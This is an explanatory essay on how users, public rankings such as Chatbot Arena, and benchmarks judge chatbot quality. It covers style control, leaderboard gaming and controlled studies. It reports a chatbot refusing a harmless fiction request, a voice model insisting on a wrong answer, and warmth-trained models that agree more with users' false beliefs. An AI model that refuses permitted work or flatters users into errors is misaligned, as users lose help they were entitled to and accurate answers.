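Users knew that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o. In most other complaints, the user has to guess whether anything has changed.

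#### ChatGPT starts swearing

In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had started swearing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a casual chat about an animated series. The writer had said things like "God damn", but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word. Colleagues had noticed the same habit, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

The writer points to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, which the company had updated that week. The guidelines discourage swearing but allow the context to override this, so ChatGPT may have sworn in this chat because it was matching the tone of the conversation. That doesn't explain why swearing would suddenly become more common, unless the update had loosened the rule, which the article doesn't show. The writer admits not knowing whether OpenAI intended the change.

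Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, offers another possibility. Users began complaining about the swearing at about the time OpenAI gave free users a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Plus and Pro subscribers an updated one. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced both changes on 6 August. The new models are therefore the most likely cause, but a new system prompt released on the same day would fit the dates equally well. OpenAI declined to comment.

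The reports show that ChatGPT swore in some conversations where nobody had asked it to, including in a recipe that called for sliced green onions, but they don't show how much more often it swore than in July. To measure that, somebody would have to count the replies without swearing as well. *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), by the testing firm Vals AI, reports such a count for the reasoning of 102 models across 200,353 runs. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 8.2% of its runs, 13 other models swore less often, and 88 never swore. The models wrote this reasoning while working on test tasks, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT swore in conversation. OpenAI could find out with a similar search of its own records.

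#### Claude refuses a story

In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), Grush complained that Claude had become preachy and kept misreading harmless requests. Grush had asked for help with a story in which aliens produce lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that it was fiction. Grush then sent the same prompts to the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, in a new chat, and it helped without objecting.

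Repeating the prompts was a good idea, and it showed that the refusal didn't follow automatically from the request. But it can't show that Claude had become stricter. If a model has always refused this request 20% of the time, two attempts will produce one refusal and one acceptance fairly often:

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

Grush would have needed to try both an older and a newer version many times to detect a change. Arguing within the first chat may not have helped, because the refusals stayed in the context and may have made further refusals more likely.

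Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened Claude's safeguards after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and the evidence is mixed. In Grush's experience, several models became more resistant, which fits a change across the whole product. But Grush had the least trouble with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which such a change should also have affected.

The article includes a poll in which half of 168 voters said they had noticed Claude pushing back harder. Another 39% said they had had no problems, even though they had opened an article about the latest models "slowly ruining" Claude.

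#### ChatGPT miscounts the letters in "seventeen"

In September 2026, a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" contains three e's, when it has four. The chatbot kept giving the wrong count even after spelling the word correctly. It also said it was running on GPT-6, so the video looked like strong evidence against OpenAI's best model.

The video didn't show GPT-6, according to an OpenAI employee whose reply appears in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026). Voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass difficult questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. The video was therefore not evidence about GPT-6. The user was still right about the answer, and could fairly complain that the product didn't pass the question on even after being told repeatedly that it was wrong.

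### Why complaints cluster

Chance alone can produce a handful of similar complaints about a popular chatbot, and these can look like proof that it has changed. If 100 million people use a chatbot in a week and one in 100,000 gets a strange reply by chance, that is 1,000 people, enough to fill several forum threads. People who get ordinary replies have little reason to post about them.

News coverage can then increase the number of complaints without any further change in the chatbot. After reading that ChatGPT has started to swear, people may notice and report a word they would have ignored a week earlier. TechRadar's writer asked colleagues whether they had seen the same thing, which is a natural but leading question. Reports from people who hadn't heard about the problem are better evidence, as are reports dated before the first headline.

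Sharing experiences can also correct a wrong explanation. Some of the users in Jordan News's report had assumed that ChatGPT was swearing because it was copying the way they spoke, and one had joked to a friend about having "broken" it. Only other people's posts gave them a reason to suspect a wider change.

Measurements of online opinion are unreliable when they draw on too few posts. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* compares Reddit discussion before and after model releases, and checks its results against a much shorter period around each release. For DeepSeek's R1, the shorter period before release contained only 24 posts, so a single post could shift a percentage by about four points. GPT-5's results were more stable. The reaction in roughly the first nine days had a correlation of 0.78 with the pattern over the longer period, so the backlash was already visible at the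 start.

User reports are most useful as an early warning. In March 2025, a month before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, the company's leaders received a surge of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the emails as one of the first signs of trouble. Users complained about Claude Code before Anthropic found the three faults behind its decline, and about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone before OpenAI counted how often the model mentioned goblins. None of these users could have identified the cause, but their reports gave the companies a reason to look for one.

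Such cases don't show how often complaints are right, because a company that investigates and finds nothing has less reason to publish a report. But some complaints are much easier to check than others. One Reddit user compared GPT-5 to a "Stepford version" of the old ChatGPT, which gives an engineer little to look for. Another wrote that GPT-5.1's thinking mode had been broken all day, returning nonsense in ten seconds for tasks that normally took a minute. That user named the model, the day and a drop in response time that OpenAI could look up in its server logs.

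## Experiments on expectation, style and preference

The Reddit user who called GPT-5 a "Stepford version" of the old ChatGPT knew which model was answering and may have read other people's opinions of it. Both could have affected the user's opinion before the first reply. Researchers can measure such effects by describing the same system in different ways. They can also hide the models' names and see which kinds of answers people vote for.

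### An AI that did nothing

Medical researchers compare new drugs with sugar pills because patients who expect to feel better often do. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues looked for a similar effect with software in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). They asked people online to unscramble words and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed.

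The first experiment had 369 participants, of whom 255 remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the instructions or solved almost none of the puzzles. One group expected no help from the AI, a second believed it was reacting to their mistakes, and a third believed it was reading their stress levels through a webcam. The second group expected to do better than the first, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no clear effect. All three groups solved about the same share of the puzzles, between 68% and 71%.

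In the second experiment, each person solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. On average, these people expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way, so their expectations were about right with the AI and too low without it. Even after finishing, they rated their performance with the AI as better.

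Negative descriptions of the AI did surprisingly little to lower these expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, asked 64 people to recognise letters flashed on a screen. They told about half of them that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and the rest that it had helped. Both groups thought they did better with the AI. Their estimates, made before and after the task, averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI "active" and 130 without it. In fact, they were only 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurate when they believed it was on.

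Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, so the negative description may have worked poorly because people doubted the whole story. In an online follow-up with 90 people, the researchers made some people pass a quiz on the negative description before continuing. These people still expected to do better overall with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right.

Both studies measured how people judged their own performance, and neither used a chatbot. Believing an AI is involved can also lower people's opinions. Kloft and colleagues describe an experiment by Ragot and others in which people rated AI-generated art lower when it was labeled as made by an AI than when it was labeled as made by a human.

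### Choosing the "weaker" model

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, studied the same question with chatbots. They asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two fictional models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy label, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for both models.

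| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The energy label makes people more likely to choose the three-star model | Supported: 39.3% chose it with the label, 4.7% without |
| The label has more effect on people who care about the environment | Supported |
| People who choose the three-star model use it more, because they feel they have already done their bit | Not supported: a median of 4.5 prompts, against 4 |
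| They are less satisfied with it | Supported: a median rating of 5.33, against 6.00 |
| They think its answers are worse | Supported: a median rating of 5.00, against 5.33 |

Klesel and Messer call the last two results a placebo effect, which is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The comparisons include only the 173 people who saw the energy label; 68 picked the three-star model and 105 the five-star one. Because people chose their own model, the two groups may have differed from the start. Somebody who finds all chatbots disappointing might see little point in the five-star model, and would probably have rated either one low. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to assign the models at random.

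The result for usage is also inconclusive, because the study had little chance of detecting a small difference in the number of prompts. The choice may still have affected how people used the chatbot.

### Overselling and underselling a real model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 162 participants to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, participants saw a page giving their model's supposed name and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them the page was accurate. Another third saw a page about a better model from the same family, and the rest saw one about a worse model. A participant could be using GPT-3.5, for example, while believing it was GPT-5.

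The description affected people's opinions before they had typed a word:

| The page described | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A better model than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A worse model than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, people who had expected a better model lowered their ratings and those who had expected a worse one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

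This result is more impressive because the two groups were not using equally good models. Since the best model in a family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, two-thirds of the people given an inflated description had the weakest model, and two-thirds of those given an unflattering one had the strongest. If using the models had fully corrected people's opinions, the second group's ratings should have ended up at least as high as the first's.

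Overselling a product can also lower people's ratings of it. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and others in which good reviews raised players' ratings of a video game that lived up to them, but lowered their ratings of one that disappointed. Morabito and colleagues saw no such reversal, though their participants used the model for only one session.

The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no clear effect on it. The description may have affected how people worked, though. On the acronym task, people given an inflated description sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers stuck more closely to the model's wording. They may have relied on the model more because they thought it was excellent. But they were also more likely to have a weak model that needed several attempts, so the description may not be the cause.

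Morabito and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the model rose when it had met their expectations and when they had become more confident about working with it. They detected no link between the change in ratings and the quality of people's work. However, GPT-5 graded that work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Such noisy scores could hide a real link. People who say a model exceeded their expectations would also, unsurprisingly, rate it more highly than before.

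The researchers conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public rankings, measure users' expectations at least as much as they measure the model. Their experiment supports this for people who know, or think they know, which model they are using, but the best-known public ranking hides the models' names.

### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The research group LMSYS started the site. The company that now runs it has used the names LMArena and, more recently, Arena.

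Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each chatbot a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one chatbot will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B) ÷ 400))

Suppose A wins 64 of its 100 contests with B. A gap of 100 points fits this result, because:

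1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.64

If B also wins 64% of its contests with C, A should be 200 points above C and beat it about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. With hundreds of models, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so the software calculates the scores that make the actual votes most likely.

Models several places apart can be almost equally popular. Sample results published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, give OpenAI's o3 a score of 1,079 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, six places lower, a score of 1,061. With an 18-point gap, o3 would be expected to win about 53% of contests between the two. A user who tried both and preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash would have no reason to think the ranking was wrong. The site now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

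### Separating style from strength

In August 2024 the ranking had some puzzling results. The small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked very high, while Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether long, heavily formatted answers were responsible. The group added style to the Bradley–Terry equation, a method it calls style control:

adjusted gap = gap in strength + effect of length × difference in length + effect of formatting × difference in formatting

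The software estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style from the same votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the software attributes those wins to length instead of the model.

The difference in length is relative:

difference in length = (length A − length B) ÷ (length A + length B)

Twenty extra tokens matter much more when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens (20 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.33) than when they have 520 and 500 (20 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 0.02). The software then rescales these differences so that a typical one counts as 1.

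LMSYS measured an effect of 0.249 for length, but only 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are equally strong and one writes an answer that is longer by one typical difference, it should win about 56% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 0.56

That advantage is equivalent to about 43 points on the ranking's scale, more than twice the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS did not control for length. The effect of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

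Style control changed several models' ranks considerably. The table shows each model's rank before and after.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style accounted for much of the two small models' positions. ChatGPT-4o stayed at the top, so style alone can't explain its position.

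The adjusted ranking may not be a ranking of ability. LMSYS did not experimentally vary the length of answers, and length can go along with quality. For instance, working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so style control could underrate a model that does this. It also doesn't correct for features left out of the equation, such as flattery.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company went back to the plain Bradley–Terry method in August 2025 for its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. For ordinary text, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default in late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

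#### Can voters see the errors?

Researchers can test the effect of style more directly by adding flaws to answers on purpose. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare such answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

This may not mean that people care more about grammar than about truth, because anyone can see that an answer is short, but spotting a false date takes knowledge or a search. Wu and Aji also had judges rate qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' judgements, especially on accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. Perhaps the crowd workers were missing the errors, in which case asking them to focus on accuracy would not help much.

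### Cheerful answers and agreeable ones

Arena later extended style control to emojis and tone. It had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had jokingly asked the chatbot to insult them.

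These win rates don't show the effect of tone alone, since the models that write cheerfully may also be better in other ways. Arena's equation partly corrects for this by estimating each model's strength separately, and positive answers still had an advantage. After Arena accounted for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok 3 fell in the ranking and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena's results don't show that voters prefer agreement to accuracy, because a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user. For example, "What a lovely recipe! Your cake sank because you opened the oven" is friendly but blames the baker. A direct test would pair a wrong answer that supports the user's theory with a correct one that contradicts it, matched for tone and length. If people chose the wrong answer, researchers would also need to check whether those people knew it was wrong, since believing a false answer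 because it fits your theory is a different mistake from knowingly rewarding flattery.

OpenAI's A/B tests of its flattering GPT-4o update were closer to real use, but the update combined several changes, so people may have liked other things about it besides the flattery.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta showed how much a company could raise a model's ranking by tuning it for voters on Chatbot Arena. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which gave longer and more enthusiastic answers, ranked near the top. The version Meta released for download ranked far lower when the site tested it.

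In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests so people could read the answers, added the downloadable version to the ranking, and changed their policies to prevent similar confusion.

Voters chose whichever of two answers they liked better, as the site had asked them to. People made a mistake later, when they took the score as a guide to a different model with a similar name. The experimental version was also among the models that dropped when Arena controlled for tone, so some voters had probably chosen it for its tone.

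### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. The study covered two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers. It mainly objected that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can inflate that score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models, and luck typically moves each score about 6 points up or down. On average, the highest score will be about 12 points too high. If the company publishes only that score, it will appear to have a better model than it does.

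LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts that this happens but says the effect is small and temporary. It estimates that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that new votes after the release would gradually remove the advantage. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests instead of 50%. LMArena says the study's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of luck.

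This answers the objection about luck, but a second objection remains. If the 27 versions really differ, the company can find out which style voters like best and release that version. New votes won't remove this advantage, because voters really do prefer the model. LMArena regards it as a benefit, since private testing helps companies find their best models. Users do gain if a version wins because it makes fewer mistakes. But if it wins because it is more enthusiastic, as the Arena version of Llama 4 may have done, the ranking is a weaker guide to what the model can do.

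Willison was disappointed that the site's first reply skipped this issue. The site had stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison thought that letting companies choose among dozens of private versions still encouraged them to game the ranking, and that hiding the rejected versions' scores deprived the public of useful information.

The study made other charges, and LMArena disputed several of them:

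- **Unequal access.** The study said that a handful of companies benefited from private testing. LMArena replied that any company could do it, and that large ones tested more models because they made more.
- **Training on the site's data.** The study reported that training on data from Chatbot Arena could improve a model's results by 112%. LMArena pointed out that this gain was on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge. The result shows that such data can help on a similar test, but not how much it would change people's votes.
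- **Inconsistent scores.** The researchers had submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points or more either way, overlapped, so chance could explain the difference.

Both sides had interests at stake. Cohere, one of the organisations behind the study, makes models that compete in the ranking, and LMArena's business depends on people trusting it. LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, at least twice as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

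In response to the criticism, LMArena promised to mark retired models and to label some scores provisional until enough people had voted after the release. Since September 2025, it has put a "preliminary" tag on any model that it tested anonymously before launch, until enough new votes come in. The tag helps with scores that are high by luck, but a company can still choose the version with the most popular style.

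### What hiding the names leaves in place

Hiding the names stops a model's reputation from influencing votes only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Sometimes a chatbot names itself, and Arena filters out votes when it detects this. A voter could also recognise a favourite model from its habits, though people may miss many of the cues that software uses to identify models. Morabito and colleagues leave open how much hiding the names helps.

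Factors other than reputation can also affect people's preferences. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the user's next message. Arena analysed the votes and found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

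The second bias could have at least two causes. A user who has spent half an hour with Claude may be used to its manner and so prefer another Claude model's answer. Or the Claude model may be better at continuing a conversation that already contains Claude's writing. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding terms to the equation, as it does for length. This makes sense for a general ranking, but if Claude models are better at continuing such conversations, the correction also removes from the ranking a real advantage that matters to someone who wants to switch models halfway through a long conversation.

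## How far impressions agree with tests of ability

Arena can average out luck because thousands of people vote. Someone choosing a chatbot for their own work can judge it only on their own tasks, and usually on just a few.

### What twenty tasks can show

Suppose model A succeeds at 70% of a user's tasks and model B at 75%. After 20 tasks each, their scores should be around 14 and 15, but luck typically moves each score by about two. B will be ahead about 57% of the time, the two will be tied about 13% of the time, and A, the weaker model, will be ahead about 30% of the time.

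Researchers usually want a test that finds a real difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. To meet that standard here, the user would need:

tasks per model ≈ 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 7.85 comes from the two percentages in the standard, the expression in brackets measures how much luck affects the scores, and 0.05 is the gap between the models. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many tasks.

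| Success rates | Weaker model ahead after 20 tasks each | Tasks per model for a reliable test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 30% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 80% | 18% | 290 |
| 70% and 90% | 3% | 60 |

Testing the first pair at ten tasks a day would take 250 days, and the companies might well replace both models before the test ended. The 3% loss that Anthropic traced to a brevity instruction in Claude Code was even smaller.

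Giving both models the same tasks helps, because hard tasks then lower both scores. If only A succeeds on 5% of tasks and only B on 10%, about 470 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference. Sudden failures are much easier to detect. If a chatbot used to get a job right nine times in ten, it would fail five times in a row by chance only once in 100,000 sets of five tries. The five tries should be in separate chats, since one bad answer in a conversation makes the next more likely.

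### Errors that more tasks don't cure

Most users judge chatbots from memory, so two equally accurate chatbots can seem to differ in ability. Imagine two chatbots that each get 75% of tasks right, one curt and one friendly. A user remembers a fifth of each one's successes, but four-fifths of the curt one's failures and half of the friendly one's. Out of 100 tasks with the curt chatbot, the user remembers 15 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 43%. For the friendly one, the remembered success rate is 55%.

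When users don't check answers, they can mistake the worse of two models for the better one. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right, but 20 of its 30 errors are too plausible for the user to catch, so it seems to have got 90 right. Model B gets 75 right, but the user misses only 5 of its 25 errors, so it seems to have got 80 right. A longer trial won't correct this, because after 1,250 tasks the user will just be more certain that A is better.

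People can misjudge results even in work they know thoroughly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 experienced programmers, run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor.

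Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Perhaps waiting felt less like work than typing did, though the trial didn't test this.

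The slowdown itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports early results from a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. With AI, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each group included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants left out some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most with those missing tasks.

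The programmers' original estimates were wrong about the tools they had at the time, and the newer trial doesn't change that. Both trials compared AI with no AI, so they don't show how well people can compare two chatbots. But they are a good reason to time the work when deciding which chatbot saves more time.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Even testers who use hundreds of questions can mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. In the best-known dispute about this, many users complained in the spring and summer of 2023 that GPT-4 had become lazier and less intelligent. OpenAI denied it, and one of its executives suggested that people were noticing old faults because they used the model more.

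In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to prove the users right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared how the March and June versions of GPT-4 responded to the same prompts. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes and passed an automatic check fell from 52% to 10%.

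Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". The model's default guess had changed, and testing only primes made this look like a collapse in ability.

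The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window uses to display the code in a box. The testing software tried to run the marks as part of the program, so the program failed. The new format was probably an improvement for people copying code out of ChatGPT, but it broke software that ran GPT-4's replies automatically.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised their paper. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% of the March version's, so GPT-4 had apparently become better at these problems. The revised prime test used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The March figure is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, since a model that labels nearly every number prime should score about 50% on such a mixture.

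Impressions and tests agree more about what changed. In the original test, the prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version usually wrote out a long answer, while the June version often gave only its verdict. The average reply fell from 821 characters in March to about four in June. A model that skips the steps will do worse on a problem that needs them, even if it is able to do them. To test capability, the researchers would have had to look for a prompt that made the June version write out its steps again.

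Users in 2023 had reason to complain, because prompts that had worked in March no longer did. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, and warned that a change in behaviour can be as disruptive as a loss of capability. But neither version of the paper showed that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

### When manner and accuracy change together

The dispute might suggest that a model's manner and ability are always separate. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing the model's manner and then measuring its accuracy.

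In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained GPT-4o and four open models further on replies that had the same content as before but a warmer tone. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This was a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test. The gap between warm and original versions grew to about 12 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. A message that does both, such as "I've had an awful week. I think antibiotics cure flu, is that right?", is therefore among those a warm model is most likely to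 get wrong.

To check whether further training of any kind would damage the models, the researchers also trained versions on colder replies. These made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The warm versions did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a small drop in the smallest model. They had mostly kept their knowledge but had become less likely to say something unwelcome, and a company that relied on the standard tests would have missed the problem.

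A warm chatbot isn't necessarily less accurate. A company can reward accuracy and warmth at the same time, which the researchers did not attempt. Two companies' chatbots also differ in many ways besides warmth, so their tone is a poor guide to which is more accurate. The result is more useful when an update suddenly makes a chatbot warmer, which is a good time to check its facts.

#### Changing a preference without losing knowledge

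Other changes of character barely affect accuracy. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPACE, a set of tests that measures personality, ability and judgement separately. The researchers trained two versions of each of four small Llama and Qwen models, one that preferred answers based on logic and one that preferred answers based on empathy and personal values. They call these preferences Thinking and Feeling, after the categories of the Myers-Briggs personality test. Many psychologists distrust that test, but the experiment needed only two contrasting sets of habits.

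Researchers compared each trained version with the original on school science questions, yes-or-no reading questions and school mathematics, making 24 comparisons in all. The score changed by less than 1.2 points in 22 of them, and the largest change was a drop of 2.25 points. Telling an untrained model in a prompt to adopt the same preference had a larger effect, lowering the science score in all six cases tested, by up to 5.65 points.

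Four of the 24 comparisons, those based on Qwen mathematics scores, are weak evidence. The larger Qwen model scored only 15.5% on the mathematics problems, although Alibaba reports a score above 90% on the same collection. The scoring software was probably failing to recognise correct answers, much as the 2023 code test did, so it could also have missed a real change. Without these four comparisons, 18 of the remaining 20 changes are still below 1.2 points.

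The two versions did differ greatly in judgement. One test gives the model a question and an indirect reply, such as "Do you fancy a curry?" and "I had one for lunch". The model has to classify the reply as yes, no, it depends, or unclear.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | Thinking version | Feeling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 23.9% | 2.7% | 72.4% |
| Asks for more information before recommending a film | – | 5.9% | 74.8% |

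Users would probably describe the Feeling version as careful and attentive, and the Thinking version as decisive. On indirect replies, the Thinking version was more accurate in all four models. On a related test of how firmly a speaker is committed to a claim, neither version was consistently better. In tasks like these, hedging is part of the answer, so manner and accuracy can't be fully separated.

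Instructions only partly undid the training. In another task, the model chose between two machines, one of which it had less information about. The original Llama picked the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time, and the Feeling version picked it 31.3% of the time. When instructed to be logical, the Feeling version picked it 66.3% of the time, still less than the original model's 78.6% under the same instruction. Liu and colleagues found that the trained preference kept its direction despite an opposing instruction in 73.9% of 138 such comparisons. Asking an agreeable chatbot to be blunt may therefore make its wording blunter without changing its judgement much.

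#### New reading, new character

Some training changes both character and knowledge, which makes it easy to credit one with the effects of the other. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) further trained copies of Llama-3-8B on 11 different mixtures of text, each with about 69 million tokens. They gave the resulting models character names, such as Literary Classicist and Legal Analyst, and tested each one with a personality questionnaire and two large tests of knowledge and reasoning.

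Both the personality scores and the test scores changed. The researchers report a "suppression advantage", in which versions with weaker social traits did better at complex reasoning. But the training texts could have caused both changes. A model trained on patents may become less sociable and keep more of its reasoning skill without either one affecting the other. Eleven versions of one small model are too few to show which explanation is right.

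The characters' names did not predict how well they scored in their own fields. On the easier of the two tests, the Health Advisor got 62% of health questions right, compared with 70% for the original model, and the Legal Analyst also did slightly worse than the original on law. All 11 versions did worse than the original on science and technology. A chatbot may sound like an expert only because it was trained on a lot of text by experts.

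A change in a chatbot's manner can also remove some of its work, as the length limit did in Claude Code, but a friendly greeting before a correct answer does not make the answer worse.

### When the tests are the poorer guide

When impressions and tests disagree, the tests are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's testers, for instance, were right to doubt the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The two strongest public models of November 2026 provide a more recent example.

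Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI estimates it from the results of models that have taken several of the same tests. In simplified form, the method assumes:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 164 should score about 60%, and one with an ability of 166 should score about 65%.

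A single ability score for each model can hide large differences between subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, a record, but on software engineering alone it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A programmer who found Fable better that autumn therefore agreed with the software engineering results, even though Astra scored higher overall.

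#### Epoch's own work

Epoch also tests models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why ordinary benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark.

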